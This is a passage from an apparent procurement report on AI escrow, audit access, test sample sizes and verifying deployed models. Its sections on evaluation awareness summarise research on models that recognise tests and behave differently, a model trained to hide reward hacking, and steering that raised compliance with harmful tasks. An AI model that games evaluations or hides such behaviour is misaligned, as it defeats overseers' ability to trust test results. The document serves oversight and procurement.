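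The board then certified Diebold anyway. It also relaxed the demand for other companies' code by requiring certified vendors only to tell it where those companies had placed their code in escrow, according to eWeek's *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*. A Diebold spokesman told Computerwoche the state had concluded that none of the vendors could comply in full. Diebold withdrew in December, leaving the market to its competitor ES&S, which promised to meet the escrow requirements.

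EFF, which represented a local campaigner in the case, blamed the withdrawal on Diebold's failure to escrow its code. That is hard to reconcile with what Diebold's lawyer told the court, unless EFF meant other companies' code. EFF fairly argued that the law exists to protect voters rather than to suit vendors. But the legislature had set a criminal penalty for failing to perform a duty that even a willing vendor might be unable to perform, and the counties that wanted to keep their Diebold machines suffered as a result.

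An AI developer would face the same difficulty, because its service depends on chip makers' drivers and often on a cloud company's private software. The contract should therefore divide the deposit into material the developer owns, material it can license for the agency, and products it can only identify by name and version. The agency can then check before award whether it could obtain those products itself.

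Two other parts of the North Carolina scheme deserve copying. One is the chief executive's continuing oath, which makes somebody senior responsible for stale deposits. The other is a state rule, reproduced by GreenInfo, that allows access without release. Authorised people can ask in writing to examine the escrowed material, and the vendor must make it available, though political parties' state chairs have to ask at least 90 days before early voting. The release conditions are weaker. The North Carolina General Assembly requires handover to the county if the vendor fails to repair or update the software, or if anyone files for the vendor's bankruptcy, but the federal objection under section 365(e) could apply to the bankruptcy trigger.

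### What to deposit

For a model, the deposit has to contain enough to recreate the production system that the agency tested.

| Item | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights, including any adapter made for the agency | Without them there is no model to run |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces the model reads | With the wrong one, the model produces nonsense |
| Serving code and settings | They load the weights, divide the work among processors and control how the model picks its words |
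| System prompts and tool definitions | They shape the answers and let the model search files or call other programs |
| Filters, including the weights of any filter that is itself a model | Without them, the restored service may answer requests that the original blocked |
| Test suite with recorded results | It shows whether the restored service behaves like the old one |
| Training-data manifest | It lists data sources, dates and filtering steps, and gives an investigator a fixed record to work from |

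The manifest only lists the data, so the developer does not have to deposit the data itself, which may be huge and include material it has no right to pass on. The agency should also get a list of required hardware and, following North Carolina's example, a list of the engineers who know the system, because they will be looking for work if the developer closes.

The developer should deposit new weights before it puts them into service. Prompts and filter rules change more often, but they are mostly small text files, so an automatic daily deposit would cost little. Each deposit needs a date and version label, and the agent should keep earlier deposits because an investigator may want the version of the system that produced a disputed decision.

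### What it costs to run one

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB) if each parameter is stored in one byte. The agency would need at least six processors with 192 GB of memory each just to hold the weights, or at least eleven if the developer stores each parameter in two bytes.

Six processors leave only 152 GB for the conversations themselves. While it writes an answer, a model keeps intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation. In a common design, the memory this takes per token is

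2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in each head, a part of the model that draws on earlier text. With 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, one token takes about 0.33 megabytes, and a 10,000-token conversation takes about 3.3 GB. A more practical server with eight processors has 536 GB of spare memory and can hold 163 such conversations at once. Newer designs use less memory, though speed may then become the limit.

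Suppose the agency has 10,000 staff and 500 of them use the model at once. It needs four of these servers, and a fifth in case one fails. The figures below assume a rental price of $5 per processor per hour and $250,000 a year for each skilled employee, including overheads. The rental price is a round number because actual prices vary with the contract and the market. Covering one post around the clock takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours. The agency would want perhaps three more for security, filters and testing.

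| Use of the deposit | Processors | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week rehearsal on one server with four people | $13,000 | $38,000 | About $50,000 |
| 90 days of full service | $432,000 | $493,000 | About $0.9 million |
| One year of full service | $1.75 million | $2 million | About $3.75 million |

Doubling the hire price would add $1.75 million to the yearly cost, but staff would still be a large part of that cost, and they are harder to find at short notice. Federal officials told GAO that agencies already lack people who understand AI. A contractor on standby may be more realistic than a new in-house team, provided the contractor takes part in the rehearsal and is covered by the release licence.

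Given these sums, escrow is better used to keep a model running while the agency moves to another supplier. Ninety days may be enough to move ordinary office work to a competing model, which will probably be better than the frozen one by then. Running the frozen model for longer makes sense if the agency has tuned it heavily, or if it is on a classified network where approving a replacement takes many months.

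### Vendors' promises to keep old models

Developers have their own reasons for keeping retired weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company's reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular ones, and safety and welfare concerns about how models respond to being replaced. Anthropic called the step small and low-cost, which is consistent with the fact that a trillion-parameter model fits on a portable drive.

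Storing a model file is much cheaper than running the model as a service. Anthropic said the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to the number of models, and it did not promise to keep old ones available. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic then made an exception and kept that model available, but The Decoder noted that it had made no similar commitment for future models.

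OpenAI has also reversed a retirement, restoring GPT-4o after some paying users said they needed more time. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, though it made no immediate change for customers who used the programming interface. An agency can't plan around such decisions.

Anthropic's promise also lapses if the company ceases to exist, which is when a customer would most want an escrow copy. The blogger thezvi pointed out this limit in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and suggested that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the duty if the weights are not yet safe to release. An agency could ask for this arrangement in its contract, along with the right to have someone examine the preserved version, which the developer would already be paying to store.

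### Release, inspection or hashes

An agency can choose among three designs, which differ mainly in how much the developer has to give away.

| | Release for use | Inspection in place | Hashes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the developer | A complete copy | Nothing except the examiners' findings | A short code for each file |
| Continuity | Yes, if the agency can run the model | None | None |
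| Verification | Only if someone tests the deposit | Yes, during each inspection | Only when someone later examines the original files |
| Added theft risk | High | Low, if examiners can't copy files | Practically none |
| Likely objections | Theft, misuse and loss of bargaining power | Staff time and exposure of trade secrets | Few |

**Release for use** is the only design that keeps a service running, but developers have good reasons to resist it. At ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, and an escrow agent that stored several companies' models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. After release, the developer could no longer watch for misuse or withdraw a dangerous model. Still, developers don't always refuse to hand over copies. The district court found that Anthropic has already delivered copies of Claude for military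 use. Where a cloud company already hosts the weights, the parties could make it the escrow agent to avoid creating another copy, though they should check whether it has invested in the developer or competes with it.

Encryption reduces the risk further. The agent can test the deposit on an isolated machine and then seal it with a key that no single party holds. One method sets the key as the point where a secret straight line crosses an axis, and gives the developer, the agency and the agent one point each on that line. Any two of them can combine their points to work out the line and find the key, but one point alone gives no information about it. If the developer disappears, the agency and the agent can open the deposit together. They could also open it before a release condition is met, so the developer has to trust the agent to wait.

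**Inspection in place** suits an agency that mainly wants verification. The developer keeps the deposit on its own premises or in a locked facility, where named examiners can run the model and read the manifest, much as North Carolina's reviewers can examine escrowed code. Developers will object to the staff time and to outsiders seeing their methods, but an agreed list of tests and a ban on copying largely address both objections. An agency using this design should arrange a second supplier for continuity, because inspection access will not keep the model available if the service stops.

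**Depositing hashes** costs almost nothing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code that changes completely if the file changes even slightly. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights. The developer calculates a hash for each file in the deposit list and gives the codes to the agent with a date. If the developer later swaps in a cleaner manifest or a better-behaved model, an examiner will notice. The codes alone do not show which model is answering the agency's requests, so that needs separate checks.

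Most agencies buying office tools could start with hashes and a right of inspection, and reserve release from escrow for the few systems whose failure would stop essential work. Each of their contracts should also require the developer to preserve the hashed files for as long as the agency might need to investigate a decision. If the developer deletes those files, the agency will have nothing to compare the hashes with.

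## Securing the right to test how the model behaves

With or without escrow, someone has to run the model on the kind of work the agency does, preferably before the agency signs a contract, but public buyers often can't do this.

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven US cities. If a system was behind a paywall, the city had to negotiate and sign the contract before anyone could try it. Cities often didn't renegotiate later, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One city bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on running them, so staff devised their own metrics. Vendors refused to tell other cities how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups. The sample leans towards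 large cities, so smaller ones with fewer specialists may do worse.

One IT director walked away when a vendor called its basic performance figures proprietary. She could do so because her city required an AI review as a condition of purchase. An agency can get the same protection by requiring bidders to let it try the exact configuration on offer for a few weeks, under a short agreement that doesn't commit it to buy. The main contract must then specify how deep later testing may go.

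### Four levels of access

The argument that the depth of an auditor's access matters goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside auditors of leading models mostly got "black-box" access, meaning they sent in questions and read the answers.

**Question-and-answer access** lets a tester run a benchmark or try to provoke bad behaviour by hand. These tests can demonstrate failures but can't rule them out, because the possible inputs are practically endless. They are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that only a rare trigger sets off. When a request fails, the tester can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.

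**Output probabilities** expose errors that sampling can miss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one, but ordinary users see only the pick. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 3% of the time. A tester who asks 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no error, while the probabilities show the 3% on the first try. Longer answers still need sampling. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri used a model's raw scores for possible next words to look for signs that it recognizes a possible test. Developers have reason to be careful with these numbers, because outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's architecture.

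**Fine-tuning access** can let testers bring out harmful abilities that safety training hid but did not remove. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures. An agency needs this level of access mainly if it plans to fine-tune the model itself, or if it worries about what others could do with a stolen copy.

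**Weights and internal activity** let the tester see the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Software can then calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, and it often finds gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. Testing its answers can only find individual cases where it does or doesn't do this. If nobody can tell the user's politics from the model's internal activity, that is better evidence that the answers don't depend on them.

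Tools for reading this activity have improved since. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system trained to translate a model's internal activity into English. The researchers tested it on a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigating that model found the cause more often with the translations than without them, and could do so without seeing the training data. But the translations contain false statements at a substantial rate, so an auditor has to confirm them by other means.

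The weights can stay with the developer, as with inspection of an escrowed model. Casper and colleagues also propose an interface that runs a remote auditor's analyses on the developer's servers.

The argument for outside access has gained support since 2024, but auditors' actual access has improved less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access is still often limited to questions and answers, and depends on the developer's discretion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before its release. An agency with a year's subscription has much more time to test a model.

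There is also a good case for the shallowest level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit, because the results come from the system itself and reflect how it would behave in practice. For office work, an agency will probably learn more from thorough question-and-answer tests of the production system than from internal data that nobody on its staff can interpret. Deeper access is worth negotiating for if an agency fears rare or concealed behaviour, as a military or benefits agency might.

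The contract should list each kind of access the agency is buying and avoid labels such as "grey-box", because a vendor could promise grey-box access and deliver any of several things. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in the term, but Casper and colleagues don't. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an organisation that has the service's logs and system prompts but no access to the model's internals.

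### Terms the testing clause has to settle

Pass marks should apply to the production system, as GSA's clause provides. A separate connection with the filters switched off is also useful, since Charnock and colleagues warn that a released model's safeguards can obscure what it can do. The contract can require both, as long as a good result on the separate connection never makes up for a bad one in production.

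The agency should publish its topics and scoring rules but keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying fault. A vendor that fails will want to see the evidence, so the agency can show it the failed cases and then replace them, while keeping a reserve of questions that it has never sent to the vendor's servers.

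Volume limits can defeat a testing right even if the vendor never refuses a test. At 100 requests a day, 3,800 tests take 38 days, which is longer than the 30-day overlap that GSA requires when a vendor replaces a major version. The clause should state the minimum number of tests the vendor must allow each day and their price.

Vendors' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and a tester who checks whether a model will help with benefit fraud has to make such attempts. The vendor should therefore exempt named testers in writing from the penalties for breaking those terms, and promise not to suspend the agency's other accounts because of their work. The vendor should not relax its filters for the testers, because they would then be testing a different product from the one the agency uses.

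The model should be retested after every change to its weights, system prompt or filters, and also on a fixed schedule in case the vendor doesn't announce a change.

The parties should agree before testing on what counts as a failure, how many failures are acceptable and how many tests the agency will run. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they struggled to interpret the figures vendors gave them, and a privacy specialist asked how her team would know whether a reported value was good. Such an office can use a pass mark like "no more than one wrong eligibility rule in 1,000 answers."

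### How many tests are enough

If a model fails at a true rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. An agency that runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million answers.

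Requiring zero failures can reject a good vendor's model. A model that fails once in 5,000 answers has one-fifth of the 0.1% failure rate set as the limit, yet it would fail the 3,000-test requirement 45% of the time. If the agency instead runs about 10,500 tests and permits up to five failures, it gets the same assurance and this model passes 98% of the time.

Comparing versions takes more tests than most people expect. If the failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed for each version is approximately

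(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so about one comparison in 20 will show a significant difference when the model hasn't changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the agency will miss a real change of this size one time in five.

| What the agency wants to establish | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, no failures allowed | 300 |
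| Failure rate below 0.1%, no failures allowed | 3,000 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, up to five failures allowed | 10,500 |
| A rise from 2% to 4% between versions | 1,140 of each version |
| A rise from 2% to 3% between versions | 3,800 of each version |

Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the last figure considerably. If the new version fixes failures on 0.5% of the questions and introduces failures on another 1.5%, about 1,600 shared questions are enough.

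An agency that writes 300 questions and words each one ten ways has 3,000 tests, but they aren't independent, because a model that handles one wording will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as about 545 independent tests, and a perfect score only puts the failure rate below about 0.55%.

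Marking the answers may cost more than generating them. At five minutes each, 3,000 answers take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's full-time work. Another AI model can do the first pass, but wrongly failing 1% of good answers would produce up to 30 false failures. People have to check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

### Test cases and real work

These calculations apply only to the kind of case the agency tested. Officials tend to write clear and complete test questions, but staff using the model paste in half an email thread, use office abbreviations and change the subject midway. A random sample of requests from a pilot is a better starting point, with extra cases to test for rare but serious mistakes.

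Past records also have gaps. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the hiring system at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that searches for candidates on a vendor's platform. She analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from a five-year period. None involved anyone aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An agency that drew its test cases from these records would never test how the system treats applicants of that age.

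The overall figures for men and women looked equal, but for mid-salary jobs, women reached the shortlist at only about 79% of the men's rate. An agency that used a single average as its pass mark would miss this gap. It should instead set a pass mark for each important group and type of work, and each will need its own large sample. Barcelona Activa's staff also chose the search terms and picked the shortlist without recording their reasons, and the vendor kept its matching logic private, so the audit could not fully separate the platform's effect from the staff's. The software alone could pass a test here while the service as a whole treated people unequally.

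### Models that recognise a test

Even a representative set of test cases may mislead if the model handles a test differently from the same request in ordinary use. A model can do this only if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use, and current models are fairly good at that.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, and the models now on sale are newer still. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't measure how often a model notices a test unprompted.

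Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without being prompted to. They translated the model's internal activity into text at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any translation referred to a test. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the written responses never mentioned a test. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, where both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. A vendor's assurance that its model's responses never mentioned being tested is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) likewise found almost no correlation between the internal signal and the written responses across six open models.

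Showing that recognition changes behaviour is harder. Researchers usually try "steering", which means adding or removing a pattern of internal activity so that the model acts as if it did or didn't suspect a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports opposite effects in two models. Steering Qwen3 away from suspecting a test raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 20% to 42%. In QwQ, compliance rose from 36% to 56% with steering *towards* suspicion, perhaps because a harmful task looks harmless in a simulation. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing activity linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

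A sceptical vendor could reasonably reply that studies relying on steering may overstate how much worse a model behaves with real users, because steering can weaken the model's safeguards directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons in QwQ most strongly associated with talk of tests and held them at their normal level. The model nearly stopped talking about tests and also refused less often, but the loss of that talk explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop arose because the same neurons also carry a signal for refusing.

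A model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to their code more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every detected mention of tests from the models' reasoning, the gap between tests and real use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. These models were trained to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in commercial products.

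A model's behavior may also depend on which kind of test its reasoning identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of following instructions than when it treated them as tests of its limits. A small change in wording could therefore affect whether a model passes.

### What recognition does to a pass mark

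Suppose a model recognises 80% of an agency's 3,000 test cases as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 600 show how it ordinarily behaves, so a perfect score puts the failure rate below about 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every case, the score sets no limit on the failure rate. This is the worst case, and the evidence doesn't show that commercial models behave so differently when they recognise a test, but no agency can rule it out from test scores alone.

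Whether a model can recognize a test probably matters little for routine accuracy, such as copying dates from a form. It matters more for refusing improper requests and treating people evenly, where the model may have learned what examiners want to see.

Comparisons between versions need the same caution. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". If a new version fails fewer safety tests, it may be safer, or it may be better at recognising when it is being tested.

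Unlike most outside evaluators, agencies have a steady supply of genuine requests. An agency can score a random sample of live answers against the same pass mark it used before award, and the contract should attach consequences to the results. If live answers fail more often than test answers on comparable work, by more than chance would explain, the agency should stop relying on the test. The scoring is best done inside the agency, where reviewers can read the original requests without sending personal data anywhere new.

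Serious misuse is too rare in live traffic for this to work, so somebody still has to write tests for it. Making them look like ordinary requests seems to make the model less likely to recognise them as tests. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the prompts of 11 evaluations rewritten to be more realistic, signs of recognition fell or stayed level on all 11, though some differences were within noise. An agency can also require the vendor to report, alongside each safety result, how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, both in its words and in its internal activity.

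Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the findings would have been unreliable. If a contract requires only "an independent evaluation", the vendor could argue that it has met its duty in such a case. The contract should treat the model as not having passed, and give the vendor a fixed period to arrange more realistic tests or deeper access.

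## Checking that the model tested is the model in service

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test, and an inspection of an escrow deposit covers only the files in the deposit. Neither helps an agency much unless someone can show that its staff are using the same system. The vendor of a hosted service can edit the system prompt, adjust the filters, replace the weights or route some requests to a smaller model. It can also compress the weights. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory the weights need by three-quarters, but the rounding changes some answers. Vendors have ordinary reasons for all of these changes, mainly cost and safety, so the live system can come to differ from the tested one without anyone intending to deceive the buyer.

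### Huawei's code and Britain's networks

The main precedent comes from telecoms. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, became a large supplier to British networks after BT chose it for a major upgrade in the mid-2000s. In 2010 it agreed with the government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where inspectors could examine its products and source code. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* explains that Huawei owned and paid for the centre, while GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led on the government's side. Staff needed the security clearance required for regular access to classified information.

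Network equipment runs binaries, the files that a build process produces from source code. To show that Huawei's binaries came from the source, the inspectors had to build the product themselves and get a result equivalent to the one Huawei shipped, a test they called binary equivalence. This is hard for any large product. In *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems*, Shi, Wen and colleagues (2021) explain that the same source can produce different files because of the build machine, the tools or the software's own design.

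The centre first tried to establish binary equivalence in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's delivery team had been sending it only part of the code. In 2015 the HCSEC Oversight Board nevertheless judged that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. In 2016 the board called binary equivalence "very challenging" but thought the early work promising. Its 2017 report described two serious problems, the incomplete code and Huawei's inability to build a product twice with the same result. The board still kept its favourable overall verdict (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, 2017).

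In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board changed its verdict and offered "only limited assurance". Huawei had by then sent the code again, and every new package contained more than the old one, but the centre could reliably rebuild only one of four trial products. The Board expected Huawei to fix all the products by mid-2020.

A year later, no British operator had been able to install the one rebuildable version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the HCSEC Oversight Board therefore could not say with confidence that the inspected code was the code used to build the installed software, more than eight years after the centre opened.

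The causes were mundane: build machines still held leftovers from earlier jobs, some outdated tools gave varying results, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

The inspectors had verified eight builds by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), but each match still came from a "bespoke project" and not from Huawei's normal process. They also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station because four operators were running different ones. The Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again counted eight builds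 and found no overall improvement in software quality. Huawei had promised equivalence for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020, but the 2021 report came too early to show whether Huawei kept that promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later described the next report as still unpublished.

The centre's testing could still reveal faults without a link between the inspected code and the equipment in use, because a fault in that code is probably in the installed product too, or at least worth looking for there. The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and in 2019 they found flaws serious enough that operators had to take extraordinary measures. A commentator in The Strategist therefore went too far in arguing that much of the testing might be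 irrelevant to the equipment in use. However, the missing link did destroy the value of a clean result. Likewise, a failed test of a model is a useful warning even if the version is uncertain, but a pass counts only for the version that passed.

AI buyers have an easier task in one respect. Weights are data, and an exact copy matches the original bit for bit, so examiners can compare the two without building anything. But vendors often compress weights or divide them among processors before serving them, and the converted files no longer match the originals. The contract should therefore identify the files that the servers load. Otherwise, as with Huawei but on a smaller scale, the examiners will have to repeat the conversion and get identical files.

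The 2019 report pointed out that linking Huawei's source code to its binaries gives no assurance about the quality or security of either. Someone still has to examine the product, which can take longer than the product's lifetime.

### Two billion lines of TikTok

The United States met this difficulty with TikTok. ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, had offered to let the American software company Oracle review its source code. In 2024, while defending a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned, the Justice Department told the court why officials had not accepted this safeguard. Complete Music Update (2024) quotes a declaration by an official named Newman, who said that ByteDance had put the code at 2 billion lines. Windows has about 50 million lines and Zoom about 10 million.

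Oracle estimated that a review would take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, or a program the size of Zoom every five or six days. The Express Tribune also reported that the estimate left out ByteDance's regular updates to the code during that time.

The government was arguing a case, so it had reason to make the task sound hopeless. Reviewers can concentrate on the code that recommends videos or handles personal data, which matters far more than the code that draws buttons. The point about updates is harder to answer, because a review that takes longer than the interval between releases always describes an old version of the product.

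Oracle still got a similar job under the later deal to separate TikTok's US business, becoming the new company's "Trusted Security Partner". Four months after the deal, Senator Markey wrote to Oracle questioning whether code review could detect manipulation of the algorithm, especially if someone hid malicious code in an urgent security patch.

Nobody can review a model's weights line by line, so the agency relies on tests, and each update makes the earlier results less useful. Checking whether the weights have changed is much faster than testing, because a computer can hash a terabyte of weights in well under an hour. An agency that needs a month to test a version should ask for fewer releases and use hashes to confirm that the weights have not changed between them.

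### Identifying a model from its answers

An agency can look for changes without the vendor's help by comparing answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe the method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

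The comparison needs a measure of how alike two answers are, such as the number of positions at which their text agrees. Call that measure *k*. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the reference and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, the gap between them is

average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time. Let *k* be 1 when two answers agree and 0 when they don't. Two reference answers agree 68% of the time, two service answers agree 52% of the time, and a reference answer and a service answer agree 56% of the time. The gap is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if both systems answered "yes" equally often.

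Small samples of answers will differ somewhat by chance. The tester can measure this by pooling the answers, splitting them at random into two groups thousands of times, and counting how often the random groups differ at least as much as the original two.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against the alterations Gao and colleagues tried, meaning it caught the typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published.

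That share is striking, but a difference doesn't prove that the answers were worse or that anyone cheated. A compressed model or an unusual setting could explain it. Llama was also easy to test, because anyone can download the weights and run a reference copy. With a closed model, the agency can save a large set of answers from its acceptance test as the reference. An escrow agent or inspector with access to the tested files could produce new reference answers later.

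Resold models give more cause for suspicion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The study used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that tries to recognise a model from its replies, and also checked three of the services with the equality test. The two methods broadly agreed. On one service, the products sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed the equality test on a set of mathematics problems and a set of science questions. Government resellers probably cheat far less often, because they are authorised and have much more to lose, so the study is better evidence that this kind of testing works than that agencies are being cheated.

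It also warns against treating a pass as proof that the service runs the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Partial rerouting is especially hard to detect. If the vendor sends a fraction *f* of requests to another model, the gap the test measures shrinks to *f*² of its full size. With one request in ten rerouted, the gap is a hundredth as large, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it. A vendor that recognised the test prompts could also send those to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Mixing the test prompts into normal traffic from ordinary accounts makes them harder to recognise.

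At the usual 5% threshold, a weekly test of an unchanged service will also raise about 2.6 false alarms a year, so the agency should repeat a failed test before complaining. A system prompt that includes today's date might also cause a false alarm. A test with a hundred prompts and ten 100-token answers to each uses 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50 at an assumed price of $15 per million. An agency could reasonably run one every week and use the results as grounds to demand an explanation.

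### Hashes and remote attestation

Stronger proof requires the vendor's cooperation. The buyer needs a hash, a short code that changes if a file changes, for every part of the tested system, and evidence that the live servers have loaded files with the same hashes. If the government runs its own copy of the model, as the military did with Claude, its staff can hash the files themselves. For a hosted service, the evidence can come from remote attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which software it is running.

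The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The check works as follows:

1. During the acceptance test, the examiner computes a hash for the weights, serving program, system prompt, filters and settings, and lists them in a manifest. The vendor shouldn't do this alone, since it could hash one set of files and test another.
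2. When a live server starts, its hardware hashes the software as it loads. The serving program then hashes the weights and the other files before using them, and adds the results to the hardware's record.
3. The agency's computer sends the server a random number. The hardware combines that number with the recorded hashes and the server's encryption key, and signs the whole statement with a secret key protected inside the chip.
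4. The agency checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the manifest. The random number shows that the statement is new, and the encryption key shows that it came from the server at the other end of the connection.
5. The agency sends its requests over that connection, and repeats the check whenever the server restarts or another one takes over.

Staff using a web page can't check the servers by hand, so the agency would run a gateway that checks them and forwards requests only to those that pass.

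This check still requires trusting that the chip maker designed the hardware properly and protected its keys. Someone must also have read the serving program, because it could hash the approved weights correctly and then pass requests to a different model. Such a program can be far smaller than TikTok's code, which makes it easier to read.

Physical access is attestation's most awkward weakness. In 2025 the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from secure processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker must attach this equipment to the server, which is difficult for an outsider but easy for the company that owns the machine. Attestation is therefore more convincing when a separate cloud company runs the servers, since a developer would then need that company's help to cheat.

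*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype that runs an audit inside a trusted execution environment, where the developer doesn't see the auditor's questions and the auditor doesn't see the weights. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the score to that model, so users can later check that they are dealing with the model that passed. This would let an agency keep its test questions secret from the vendor, which an ordinary hosted test can't do.

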